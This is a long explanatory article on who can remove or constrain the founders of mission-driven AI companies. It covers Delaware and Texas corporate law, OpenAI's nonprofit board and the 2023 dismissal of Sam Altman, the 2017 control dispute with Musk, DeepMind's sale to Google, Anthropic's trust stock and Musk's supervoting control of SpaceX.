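# Who can remove or constrain the founders of mission-driven AI companies

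## What removing a founder means in law

Several companies that build advanced AI say they exist to serve humanity, and have written that purpose into their governing documents. OpenAI's founders started it as a nonprofit. Anthropic's founders set it up as a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the stockholders' returns. At both companies a founder is also the chief executive and has the most say over daily decisions, so that founder is the person the stated purpose would most need to restrain.

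Suppose the founder and CEO of a mission-driven AI company orders a model release that the mission forbids. In a Delaware corporation, the board of directors is the first body that can stop it. (OpenAI's founders and Anthropic's both chose Delaware.) Under section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the company or directs the people who do, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. A majority of directors can therefore cancel the release without dismissing anyone. If the founder ignores them, or they expect the same dispute to recur, they may want to remove the founder. That is harder, because the founder may be able to remove them first.

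### The positions a founder holds

A founder's power comes from positions that anyone could hold. "Founder" is not a legal office, and Delaware's corporation statute gives no one power for having started a company. Most founders are officers, directors, stockholders and employees at once, and each position ends in a different way.

Officers, such as the CEO, run the company. Under section 142(b), they serve on whatever terms the bylaws or the board set. In practice, the board appoints the CEO, and a majority of directors can dismiss them. Stockholders normally can't, even with most of the votes. John Gorman, the majority stockholder of Westech Financial, tried to do so after a voting agreement stopped him from electing a majority of the board. He used his votes to adopt a bylaw that let stockholders dismiss officers, then dismissed the CEO under it. Hodgson Russ' *Gorman v. Salamone* recounts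 that the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, struck down the bylaw in 2015 because choosing officers is among the directors' most important functions. Gorman could have used the same power if it had been in the certificate of incorporation (the charter, which ranks above the bylaws).

Directors don't remove one another. Under section 141(k), the holders of a majority of the shares entitled to vote in director elections may remove any director, with or without cause. So a founder who loses the CEO post ordinarily keeps the board seat, along with its vote and the right to inspect the company's records.

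Section 141(k) has two exceptions that matter for AI companies. If the board is "classified", meaning directors serve staggered terms and only some face election each year, stockholders need cause to remove a director unless the charter says otherwise. And if the charter lets one class of stock elect certain directors, only that class can remove them without cause, so even a holder of 51% of the ordinary votes cannot. Anthropic's Class T stock works this way. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised the company on the design, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a class with a very small financial claim whose purpose is to let a group of trustees elect directors.

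Courts can also remove a director, but rarely. Under section 225(c) of the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter, the Court of Chancery may do so only after a felony conviction or a judgment for disloyalty connected with the director's duties to the company. The court must also find that the director acted in bad faith and that removal is necessary to avoid irreparable harm. A founder who releases a model too early, believing it safe, would not meet these conditions.

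Shares are property, so a founder who has lost every job at the company can still vote them unless an agreement requires the founder to sell them back. Employment is governed by contract. Ending it may require the company to pay severance, but it doesn't remove the founder from the board or take away the founder's shares.

Companies can change many of these rules. A charter can create supervoting stock, which carries more votes per share (section 212(a)), and can give one director more votes than another (section 141(d)). Bylaws can change less, so the charter is the first place to check how secure a founder is. In 2009 the board of Nutrisystem, a listed company, adopted bylaws under which stockholders could remove a director only for cause and only by a two-thirds vote. According to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Court Invalidates Supermajority Bylaw to Remove Directors Without Cause* (2017),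 the company dropped the first condition after a 2015 ruling that a company cannot require cause if its directors don't serve staggered terms. The Court of Chancery struck down the second in 2017 because section 141(k) lets a majority remove directors. A company that wants its directors to be hard to remove has to use methods the statute allows, mainly staggered terms and separate classes of stock.

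### Nonprofits and public benefit corporations

A nonprofit has no stockholders. Delaware law treats it as a "nonstock" corporation and applies most of the same rules, with members in place of stockholders. But many nonprofits have no members apart from their directors, so the board chooses its own successors. Morley and his co-authors cite hospital boards as the familiar example.

Nobody outside the board can vote the directors out, so a founder who picks the first board has some influence over every later one. But the founder has no shares to vote, and the majority that removes a founder as CEO can also remove them from the board at the same meeting, as the board of OpenAI's nonprofit did to Sam Altman in November 2023. The directors' legal duties are nearly the same as those of business directors. An analysis of Altman's removal in LegalTech News cites a 1991 Delaware decision that holds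 nonprofit directors to the standards judges developed for companies with stockholders.

The PBC form changes what directors must consider, but not who elects them. Section 365(a) of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires the board to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. Delaware has allowed PBCs since 2013, but no court there had ruled on their directors' duties until July 2026, when the Court of Chancery decided *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. MPower Financing, a lender and PBC, was short of cash and took a financing that would raise two investors' combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued. In an ordinary corporation, directors who sell control must seek the best price reasonably available. Greco and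 Guarnera (2026) report in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* that the court found this rule incompatible with section 365(a), because directors of a PBC may not seek the best price to the exclusion of the other two interests.

The court also dismissed the suit, because section 365(b) protects any balancing decision that is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it. The balancing duty therefore allows directors to act against a founder for the sake of the mission but seldom requires them to. A PBC board could probably avoid liability whether it dismissed a highly profitable founder for endangering the mission or kept that founder, citing the returns.

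The statute also gives the public no vote. Directors must weigh the interests of people whom a dangerous model might harm, but under section 365(b) they owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. The company must report on its progress to stockholders at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it. Only stockholders with a sizeable holding can sue over how directors balance these interests.

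### What protects a founder

Board seats, votes, charter or contract terms, and the loyalty of staff and investors can keep a founder in place.

A founder's first protection against being dismissed as CEO is board seats, because dismissal takes a majority of the directors at a meeting. A founder with enough allies on the board wins that vote. Even one seat helps, because section 141(f) lets a board act without a meeting only if every director consents in writing. By refusing to consent, the founder can force the other directors to hold a meeting, which the founder can attend.

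Whoever can elect and remove the directors can change the board majority that decides whether to keep the CEO. Supervoting stock can let a founder keep that power after selling most of the company.

Charter and contract terms can override both. Investors may have the right to fill certain board seats, or stockholders may sign a binding agreement to vote a certain way, as Gorman had. Vice Chancellor Slights, ruling in a dispute over the dismissed co-founder of the software company QLess, remarked that many early-stage companies divide control between the founder and the investors this way.

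A company's legal documents don't show how loyal its staff are to its leader. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but he was back within days, after more than 90% of the staff had demanded his return. Companies outside AI face the same problem. When directors of the company that owns the Market Basket grocery chain moved against its chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, in May 2025, they had heard that his allies were preparing a staff walkout and a customer boycott like those of 2014. They suspended him and key members of his team before investigating, which a judge later accepted as a reasonable business decision.

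### A seven-seat board

Suppose a company has seven directors. The founder is CEO, holds one of the seats, and has 51% of the stockholders' votes. All the stockholders together elect every director, the terms are not staggered, and the charter contains nothing unusual. The founder orders a release that the mission forbids, and four of the other six directors want the founder out.

Four of the seven directors are both a quorum and a majority, so they can dismiss the CEO at a meeting and cancel the release. If only those four attend, three votes are enough. They cannot remove the founder from the board or take away the founder's shares. The founder can respond under section 228, which lets stockholders with enough votes to pass a measure at a meeting pass it by signing a written consent instead, with no meeting and no prior notice. The founder signs a consent that removes the four directors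 and names their replacements, then delivers it to the company. The new board reappoints the founder as CEO, and the release goes ahead.

So 51% beats four seats, if the founder uses it. When the founder uses it is what decides most real fights.

A founder who hears of the plan first can deliver the consent before the meeting starts and remove the four directors before they vote. The four therefore have good reason to keep the plan secret, but Delaware judges have disagreed over whether they may. An older line of Chancery decisions held that it was improper to spring a dismissal on a director with voting control, because the surprise took away the director's chance to change the board in time. Cleary Gottlieb's *Terminating the CEO Some Practice Tips from the Delaware Supreme Court* traces this line to a 1992 case.

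The Delaware Supreme Court took a different view in a case very like the example. Eldon Klaassen founded Allegro, a maker of software for energy traders, in 1984. In 2007 he owned nearly all of it and began selling preferred stock to investors, for $40 million in total. The governing documents provided for seven directors, but the two sides filled only five seats: Klaassen's own, two for the investors' representatives and two for outsiders. Klaassen could have elected one more director with his common stock but did not. Sales fell far short of forecast, and by October 2012 the other four directors had agreed to replace him. They did not warn him because they feared what he might do while he still had access to the company's bank accounts and intellectual property. One of them gave him a false reason for the general counsel's presence at the November 1 meeting, where they dismissed him.

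Klaassen still had a majority of the votes. He spent the next weeks negotiating a consulting role, then joined the board's compensation committee and commented on his successor's contract. He waited until June 2013, seven months after the meeting, to deliver written consents removing the two outside directors and electing three of his own, and to sue to get his job back. The trial court upheld one removal and one election. It would not restore him as CEO, and the Supreme Court agreed. Justice Jacobs wrote in *Klaassen v. Allegro Development Corporation* (2014) that directors need not give a CEO advance notice that they may dismiss him at a regular meeting. Deception could at most have made the dismissal voidable, and Klaassen had lost the right to undo it because he had gone along with it for so long.

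The law is less settled on how far directors may mislead a founder. In October 2025 the Court of Chancery decided a case among five co-founders who were all directors and officers of the same company. Three of them had dismissed the other two from their offices at a meeting whose agenda promised one of the two "recognition and role expansion". The bylaws required only three days' notice and no statement of purpose, and the president had given about a month. The court undid the dismissals anyway because the agenda was misleading (Walter, 2025, *Bait and Switch Board Meeting Notice Renders Officer Removals Improper*). In April 2026 the same court upheld the dismissal of Demoulas. According to ArentFox Schiff's *No Advance Notice Required*, the judge rejected earlier cases that had seemed to require a warning, and held that only an affirmative misrepresentation that induces a director to attend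 counts as trickery. The two rulings are not fully consistent, since the co-founders who won in 2025 had not attended their meeting. For the four directors in the example, it looks safe to say nothing before a regular meeting but risky to send a false agenda.

A different charter would change the outcome more than any of this. Open Casebook's *DGCL. Sec. 228* notes that larger listed companies often forbid written consents. The founder would then need a stockholders' meeting, which requires at least ten days' notice. Only the board or someone named in the charter or bylaws can call a special meeting, and the four directors would be unlikely to do so. The founder might have to wait for the annual meeting, which would give the directors time to hire a new CEO and decide what happens to the model. If 13 months had passed since the last annual meeting, the founder could ask a court to order one.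 Staggered terms could make the wait longer. If a separate class of stock had elected the four directors, the founder's 51% could not remove them without cause, however early the founder learned of the plan.

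## The view that an independent mission board must be able to dismiss the founder

In the seven-seat example, the founder wins by using 51% of the stockholders' votes to replace the directors. Some people conclude that nobody who founds or funds a company building very powerful AI should have enough votes to do this. They would give a nonprofit board control of the company, choose directors who gain nothing when the company's value rises, and let a majority of them dismiss the CEO. OpenAI's founders made this argument, and the company used a version of this design from 2019 until October 2025.

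### The argument in its holders' words

In June 2023 an interviewer at a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco asked Altman why anyone should trust him. "You shouldn't," he replied, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman*. "No one person should be trusted here." He pointed out that he had no supervoting shares and added, "The board can fire me. I think that's important." Robison (2023) reported from the same event that he also had no equity. Analytics India Magazine's fuller version of his answer includes his wish for the board to become more democratic over time, until it included all of humanity.

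OpenAI's founders worried about a rival having too much power over AI before they worried about each other. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk, who would become OpenAI's largest early donor, that if humanity was going to develop AI anyway, someone other than Google should do it first (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). Altman told a court in May 2026 that he and his co-founders had started OpenAI partly because they believed no one person should be in charge of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human abilities across every subject. *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) also reports that he distrusted promises to give up control later, because he had worked with many startups and leaders who controlled a successful company rarely gave it up.

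Money makes this worse. The best evidence is an email from two other co-founders, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and the engineer Greg Brockman, who were negotiating with Musk and Altman in September 2017 over a planned for-profit company. In the email, which OpenAI (2024) later published, they admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their decisions. They hadn't pressed the question of control because "we thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?" At the time they owned no such equity. AFP's *Musk 'was going to hit me,' OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026) reports Brockman's testimony that his stake in OpenAI was worth $30 billion by May 2026.

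If founders can't rely on their own future judgment, somebody without a stake has to be able to enforce the promises they make now. Altman's first plan, emailed to Musk in November 2015, was for bylaws that required the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. Researchers' employment contracts would mention the rule. Altman, Musk and Sutskever would sit on the board and elect two outsiders. But the bylaws that took effect in January 2016, included in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity registry, contain no such rule. They give the board general control of the nonprofit and the power to dismiss its officers. To stop a release, the board would have to know about it and use those powers.

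In 2018 OpenAI published a Charter, which is a statement of principles, not its certificate of incorporation. Fortune (2023) quotes its best-known line, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." Brockman had written to Musk in January 2018 that "our fiduciary duty should be to humanity." Someone who owes a fiduciary duty must put another party's interests first. Since humanity can't vote or attend meetings, directors had to act for it under OpenAI's design.

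### The fight over control in 2017 and 2018

Most of the evidence about this dispute comes from emails, messages and notes that OpenAI published while defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). OpenAI chose what to publish, so the selection probably favors its side, though Musk wrote several of the most revealing emails.

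By the summer of 2017 OpenAI's founders agreed that donations would not pay for the computing they needed. Sutskever estimated in July that AGI would take somewhat less than $10 billion of hardware. On August 11 OpenAI's software beat a leading player of the video game Dota 2, and Musk wrote that night that it was time for "the next step". The founders spent the next six weeks negotiating the terms of a for-profit company.

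Musk wanted most of the equity and wanted to be CEO. Altman testified that Musk first suggested 90% and later accepted less, but always a majority, according to TAG24's *Sam Altman says Elon Musk "wanted 90%" of OpenAI during feisty trial*. On September 4 Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between Musk and the others, told Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about holding 50% to 60%.

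Musk planned for the first investors, among whom he would hold a supermajority, to appoint four directors. The common stockholders would elect three, and he expected those seats to go to Sutskever, Brockman and Altman. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly. The board would grow to 12 members and perhaps 16, at which point his four seats would be a quarter of the total, the lowest share he was comfortable with.

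However, a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. Once Musk had filled his four seats, any two of his appointees could have blocked an addition, so the board could have grown past seven only with his consent. He doesn't seem to have seen this as a trap. He thought boards of sensible people almost never split on a vote that mattered, and he wrote that if everyone they had invited to join was against them, "we should probably lose."

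Musk gave his co-founders two reasons for wanting control of OpenAI. He said he had suffered from lacking control before, and he wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. AI Central's *A Billion-Dollar Myth* recounts Brockman's testimony that Musk had Zip2, his first company, in mind. When the co-founders asked what would happen to OpenAI after his death, Musk said he might pass it on to his children. Altman called this a "hair-raising moment".

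On September 15 Musk's wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation to serve as the new OpenAI. Five days later Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They said they wanted to work with Musk so much that they would give up equity and make themselves "easily firable", but they objected that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he didn't want that control. They answered that his conduct in the negotiation showed how much it mattered to him, and that he would probably keep it later, whatever he intended now. They thought it was a mistake to create a structure in which he "could become a dictator" if he chose to, when they could create one that prevented that.

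Musk had argued that Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever's best protection was their freedom to quit. They disagreed, because once OpenAI was close to AGI, the company would matter far more than any individual who left.

In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman wrote that they hadn't been able to fully trust Altman's judgment during the negotiation. They didn't understand why he cared so much about the CEO title, and they said his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They also credited him with standing up to Musk over control when they had been ready to let the matter drop. Sutskever and Brockman rejected Musk's terms but had doubts about both men who might run the company, which is a reason to want a structure that works whoever is in charge.

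Musk replied within minutes that he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others made a firm commitment to stay. Altman wrote that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit. According to OpenAI's first public account of the dispute, Musk had already withheld money during the talks, and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, had covered the shortfall.

In early October, according to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Zilis relayed what Musk would count as commitment: two more seats on the nonprofit's board, a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for some time, and an agreement not to poach staff. They never accepted. Brockman's notes from November rank the alternatives: a public benefit corporation with "appropriate control structure", then a well-funded nonprofit, then leaving to start again elsewhere. He admitted in the notes that "the true answer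 is that we want him out", but also that taking the nonprofit from Musk and converting it without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". They considered removing Musk from the board and decided against it.

Musk then pressed them to merge OpenAI into Tesla. On January 31, 2018, he wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that he would reduce his involvement to almost nothing unless things changed. He said goodbye to the staff on February 20. *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) notes that he cited a conflict with his role at Tesla, which was also developing AI. OpenAI says he left because he thought it could never raise enough money, and both reasons could be true.

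In late 2017, Brockman noted Musk's claim that he had supplied about 70% of OpenAI's cash. In an ordinary startup, that would usually have bought him control. Because OpenAI was a nonprofit, his money bought no shares, so he could stop funding it or leave, but he could not outvote the others. This is fairly good evidence for the mission-board view, but it is weaker than it looks because the people who resisted him were other founders, not independent directors.

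### How the design worked in 2023

The founders still needed billions of dollars. In March 2019 Brockman and Sutskever announced a structure meant to let investors put in money without gaining control. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) explains its layers.

1. The nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., sat at the top under its own board.
2. It owned and controlled a small company called OpenAI GP LLC.
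3. That company was the general partner of OpenAI LP, a limited partnership in which investors and employees held stakes. In a limited partnership the general partner makes the decisions, while the limited partners contribute money and share the returns.
4. OpenAI LP owned most of an operating company, and Microsoft owned 49%. OpenAI GP LLC managed this company as well.

The nonprofit's directors could therefore direct everything below them, although the nonprofit's own financial share of the operating company was half or less.

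Investors and employees agreed to a cap on their returns, with any excess going to the nonprofit. They also signed agreements that put the Charter ahead of their financial interests. One of these, OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), warns investors on its first page that the company may never make a profit and has no obligation to. The operating company's agreement advised them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". These terms made it hard for investors to complain later that the board had sacrificed profit for safety.

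The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* describes how investors got no board seats, including Microsoft, which had put in billions. *Sam Altman says OpenAI won’t go public now* (Shin, 2023) reports that Altman defended keeping investors at a distance by saying that a company developing superintelligence would probably make decisions that public investors "would view very strangely". That is an argument for a mission board, but a founder who simply wanted to act without constraint could also make it.

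The limit on directors' financial stakes is less clear. Fortune (2023) reported that no director could hold a financial interest in OpenAI. Aprill and colleagues say only that most of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman were independent and had no interest in the for-profit entities.

OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were founders and executives. The other three were Quora co-founder Adam D'Angelo, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, a researcher at a Georgetown University center on technology policy. Under the January 2016 bylaws, which The Economist was still citing that month, a majority of the directors at a meeting could dismiss the CEO with or without cause, and any two directors could call a special meeting on 48 hours' notice. David Schizer, a law professor who testified for Musk, also concluded that a simple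 majority was enough until October 2025, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026).

Removing a director was even easier. The bylaws made the directors the nonprofit's only members, and members could remove a director by written consent. The founder holds this power in the seven-seat example, but at OpenAI any four of the six directors held it. The other four directors could have removed Altman and Brockman from the board in an afternoon. They would then have been the whole board and could have dismissed Altman as CEO by unanimous written consent.

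If all six OpenAI directors took part, the three outsiders needed a fourth vote to remove Altman, and it had to come from a founder. Sutskever gave them that vote in November 2023. If he had sided with Altman and Brockman, the vote would have been tied three to three and Altman would have kept his job.

### Objections and replies

No owner can replace an independent mission board that acts badly. *Non-profit motives*, an article about Altman's dismissal, describes such a board as "answerable only to itself". The state attorney general can enforce a charity's purposes, but Aprill and colleagues describe Delaware as "remarkably hands-off" and point to regulators' depleted budgets. They also note that Delaware lets only a charity's members sue on its behalf. At OpenAI the members were the sitting directors, so a director who lost their seat could also lose the right to sue.

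Defenders of the design can reply that letting stockholders fire the board would bring back the financial pressure the design was meant to keep out. An attorney general has no financial stake in the company. The Delaware Attorney General's *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025) reports that the office reviewed OpenAI's restructuring plan for more than a year before accepting a revised version in October 2025. That kind of review suits a slow corporate transaction but would do little about a bad decision that a board made over a weekend.

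The board also chooses its own members, which gives founders a say in who will judge them. After Musk left, Zilis joined the board and, by OpenAI's account, helped the others manage Musk's moods. BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* recounts that several senior directors later resigned, often citing conflicts of interest. The 2016 bylaws set the board's size at one to seven directors and reserved no seats for outsiders, so they allowed the founders to end up with half the votes. This is a fault in OpenAI's version that a better rule could fix. If outsiders had been required to hold a majority of the seats, they could have acted without a founder's help.

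But outsiders may not understand the technology. Musk wanted every director to have a deep understanding of technology and at least a basic understanding of AI. The directors who knew most about OpenAI's models in 2023 were the executives the board was supposed to supervise. Outsiders also depend on the CEO for information. Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). A defender can answer that directors don't need to understand a model to notice that the CEO is hiding things, and can dismiss a CEO for that alone. Toner gave roughly this reason for dismissing Altman, saying that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company. The reason is sound, but directors can act on it only if they discover in time what the CEO is hiding.

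An objection about money is harder to answer, because better bylaws wouldn't remove a company's dependence on its funders. OpenAI needed Microsoft's cash and computers, and Microsoft could threaten to withhold them without holding a vote. Marcus, in *No one person should be trusted here*, summarizes the journalist Jeremy Kahn's argument that OpenAI had in practice been handing control to Microsoft since their first deal in 2019. The structure denied investors a vote, and its defenders can fairly say that a threat to withdraw support is weaker than the power to replace the board. Musk made such a threat in 2017 and still didn't get control. But OpenAI was then a small laboratory that spent about $30 million a year on computing, and Brockman testified in 2026 that the annual figure had reached $50 billion.

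## The view that founders should keep control

People who would leave power with the founder also point to OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's money. They expect a company's backers to push it eventually towards whatever pays best, and they doubt that a part-time board will resist for long. They would rather give the founder enough votes to block any attempt to dismiss him or her.

### Why a founder might need to be secure

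The 51% of votes that let the founder defy the mission in the seven-seat example could also let the founder protect it. Suppose four of the seven directors want to release a profitable model, and the founder refuses because release would violate the mission. With 51% of the votes, the founder can replace the four directors by written consent and keep the model off the market. With 10%, the founder can only argue, and the four can dismiss the founder and appoint a CEO who will release the model.

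Supporters of founder control think the second situation is more likely. Investors buy shares to make money, and most of them had no part in choosing the mission, whereas the founder chose it and may have turned down easier ways to get rich. A CEO whom the board can dismiss at any moment may also approve a dangerous project for fear of being fired for refusing. This is probably the best point in the argument, though it is hard to test because there would be no refusal on record and nobody outside would know the CEO had disagreed.

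Elon Musk has made a similar argument about Tesla, the carmaker he runs. Mint reports that he wanted more votes before he would feel comfortable building up Tesla's AI work, because he feared that activist investors would take over the company. When lawyers asked him about this during his suit against OpenAI, he said he wanted to prevent a situation like the one in *The Terminator*. Tesla has a single class of stock with one vote per share. It considered giving Musk supervoting stock but concluded that it could increase his control only by issuing him more shares. Shareholders approved a plan to do that in late 2025.

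According to Fortune (2026), founders who list a company with two classes of stock usually make the milder claim that extra votes let them concentrate on a longer-term vision, while critics say the votes make founders less accountable. A long-term vision isn't necessarily cautious, because a founder who is free to ignore a bad quarter can use that freedom to delay a dangerous model or to spend years of profits building one.

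### DeepMind's negotiations with Google

DeepMind is the case that supporters of founder control can cite most easily. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the London AI laboratory, spent much of 2013 negotiating its sale. *DeepMind and Google* reports that Google paid $600 million in January 2014 and that the agreed terms included DeepMind operating as a separate entity. After the sale, Google set up an AI ethics board, but the public learned little about it.

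DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for more independence, and proposed a partial spinout and a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use. People familiar with the plans told the Wall Street Journal that the founders didn't think a single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. Alphabet, Google's parent, ended the talks in late April 2021, more than seven years after Google bought DeepMind. According to Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work.

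Because Hassabis and his colleagues had sold the company, they could only ask its owner to change its legal structure. If they had kept a majority of the votes, they could have changed it themselves. The episode is good evidence that an owner won't readily give back control it has paid for, whatever it agreed to when it bought the company.

The DeepMind case is weaker evidence that founders should have that control. DeepMind's leaders asked for a structure closer to OpenAI's nonprofit than to a company that Hassabis would control. The failure of the talks also doesn't show that Google later forced them into a dangerous release. And they chose to sell, which shows that the benefits of a rich parent company compete with a founder's commitment to independence.

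### How few shares a founder needs

Supervoting stock lets founders raise money without ending up in Hassabis's position. Usually each founder share has ten votes and each investor share has one.

Suppose a company has 1,000 shares. The founder holds 91 shares with ten votes each, for a total of 910 votes. Investors hold the other 909 shares, with one vote each. The founder owns 9.1% of the company and wins every vote that needs a simple majority.

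More generally, suppose the founder's shares make up a fraction *x* of the equity and have *k* votes each, while all other shares have one vote. The founder has a majority when *kx* is greater than 1 − *x*, so *x* must be greater than 1/(*k* + 1). With ten votes a share, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9.09%, slightly less than the founder's 9.1% in the example. Some companies use 20 votes a share, which lowers the threshold to about 4.8%.

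If DeepMind's founders had originally owned all of their company, they could have sold 90% of it on these terms and kept control, although Google might not have wanted to buy.

### Musk's votes at SpaceX

Musk has much more than the minimum at SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company he founded and runs. SpaceX became an AI developer on February 2, 2026, when it acquired xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot. Musk already controlled both companies. SpaceX then sold shares to the public for the first time, on terms set out in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a preliminary prospectus dated June 3.

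The public bought Class A shares, which have one vote each. Class B shares have ten. The prospectus put Musk's share of the votes at 82.3% if the banks selling the stock used their option to buy extra shares. They used it in full, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). The share counts in the prospectus, with those extra shares added, give this breakdown:

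| Holding | Shares (billions) | Share of equity | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, unrestricted Class B | 3.92 | 29.8% | 60.8% |
| Musk, restricted Class B | 1.30 | 9.9% | 20.2% |
| Musk, Class A | 0.85 | 6.5% | 1.3% |
| Everyone else, Class B | 0.48 | 3.6% | 7.4% |
| Everyone else, Class A | 6.61 | 50.3% | 10.3% |

Musk holds about 46% of the equity, including shares in trusts for which he is trustee. An earlier estimate in Fortune (2026) put his share at 42% of the equity and 79% of the votes. His voting majority is far larger than that of Anthropic's founders, whose Class F share gives them 50.1% of general stockholder votes.

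The 1.3 billion restricted shares are pay that Musk hasn't yet earned. He keeps one billion of them only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values between $500 billion and $7.5 trillion and establishes a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. The other 302 million depend on similar market values and on data centers in space that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. Those 302 million shares replaced an award from xAI that SpaceX had converted into one-vote shares. Musk can already vote all the restricted shares. Without them he would still have about 78% of the votes, with about 40% of the equity.

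### The clause on his removal

A founder with 82% of the votes can already replace any director whom all the stockholders elect. SpaceX's charter gives Musk two further protections.

The first concerns the board. Class B holders, voting separately, elect 51% of the directors, rounded up. The prospectus lists eight directors, so they elect five, and they can remove those five at any time, with or without cause. Musk holds more than 90% of Class B, so he alone chooses this majority. His share of the combined vote lets him choose the other three as well.

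Under the second protection, nobody can remove Musk from the board, or as chief executive or chairman, without the approval of a majority of the Class B votes. The clause doesn't mention his third post, chief technical officer. The prospectus's description of the clause mentions no exception for illness or misconduct.

This is unusual even among companies with supervoting stock. In their Reuters report on the clause, Wang and Binnie explain that boards at such companies typically keep the formal authority to remove a CEO, although the founder's votes may influence their decisions. Lucian Bebchuk, a corporate governance scholar at Harvard Law School, told them that the clause "is not common" and that controlling shareholders normally "rely on their power to replace the board."

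It matters whether Musk can block his own dismissal or must replace the directors who dismissed him, because in the second case the dismissal stands for some time. Eldon Klaassen had a majority of the votes at Allegro and still lost his job for good, because he waited seven months to use them. Even a founder who acts within a day does so after the board has publicly declared them unfit. In that day the directors can cut off the founder's access to the company's computers, explain themselves to staff and halt a release. SpaceX's directors would not have that time, because Musk would remain CEO even if five of the eight voted to dismiss him.

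They might have more success ordering a stop to a particular model, since the clause protects Musk's positions, not each of his decisions. But Musk could then replace the Class B directors by written consent, which SpaceX's charter expressly allows both for stockholders as a whole and for Class B alone.

Supporters of founder control can also use the point about timing to argue their side. A model's developer can't recall it once other people have copies. If a board dismissed a cautious founder on Friday and released the model on Saturday, the founder could elect a new board on Sunday, but it would be too late to undo the release. A veto over dismissal therefore protects a founder who wants to prevent a release better than ordinary supervoting stock does. But the same veto also protects a founder who wants to rush a release, because it takes away the few days in which directors could have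 stopped them.

Musk's control could also outlast most of his investment. When he sells a Class B share to an outsider, it becomes a Class A share and loses its extra votes. But Class B holders can elect most of the board until no Class B shares are left, and SpaceX can issue new ones only to Musk, his family and certain related entities. To keep control of the board and of his own removal, he only needs to hold more Class B shares than everyone else combined. The other Class B holders have about 477 million, or 3.6% of the company, so the 9.1% threshold doesn't apply to him.

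Once a 366-day limit on his sales ends, Musk could sell every share he controls except the restricted ones and still have nearly three quarters of the Class B votes, for as long as the restricted shares remained outstanding. He would then choose most of SpaceX's directors while holding no shares that he had fully earned. Bebchuk and a co-author, Kobi Kastiel, have warned that Musk can reduce his financial stake while keeping much of his control. They add that he might not always be the best person to run SpaceX, even if he is now.

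### Limits on lawsuits

Shareholders who can't outvote a founder can sometimes sue. One Tesla shareholder, who owned nine shares, persuaded a Delaware court to cancel Musk's 2018 pay package, though a higher court later restored it. Tesla has since moved its incorporation to Texas, as SpaceX had done in February 2024. SpaceX's bylaws make a similar suit nearly impossible.

Under SpaceX's bylaws, shareholders must hold at least 3% of the outstanding shares, alone or as a group, to sue on the company's behalf, for instance over a director's breach of duty. After the offering, that was about 395 million shares, worth roughly $53 billion at the offering price of $135. Among SpaceX's directors and executives, only Musk and funds linked to director Antonio Gracias held that much.

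Shareholders who meet the other conditions must bring nearly all internal disputes to the Texas Business Court, a state court for commercial cases. They give up their right to a jury. They also can't bring a class action unless the company agrees. If a court permanently refuses to transfer a dispute to the Business Court, it goes to private arbitration in Houston. When shareholders file more than three similar claims within three years, the arbitrators decide the first before the rest. If a court rules that shareholders can't be made to arbitrate, the case moves to a federal court in Houston or, failing that, to the local state courts.

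A Texas statute presumes that directors and officers acted in good faith and on an informed basis. A shareholder who gets a hearing must rebut one of the statute's presumptions and then prove a breach of duty that involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers. Because carelessness isn't enough, a shareholder lawsuit would probably fail against an executive who released a dangerous model after a hasty safety review, as long as the executive hadn't lied or knowingly broken the law.

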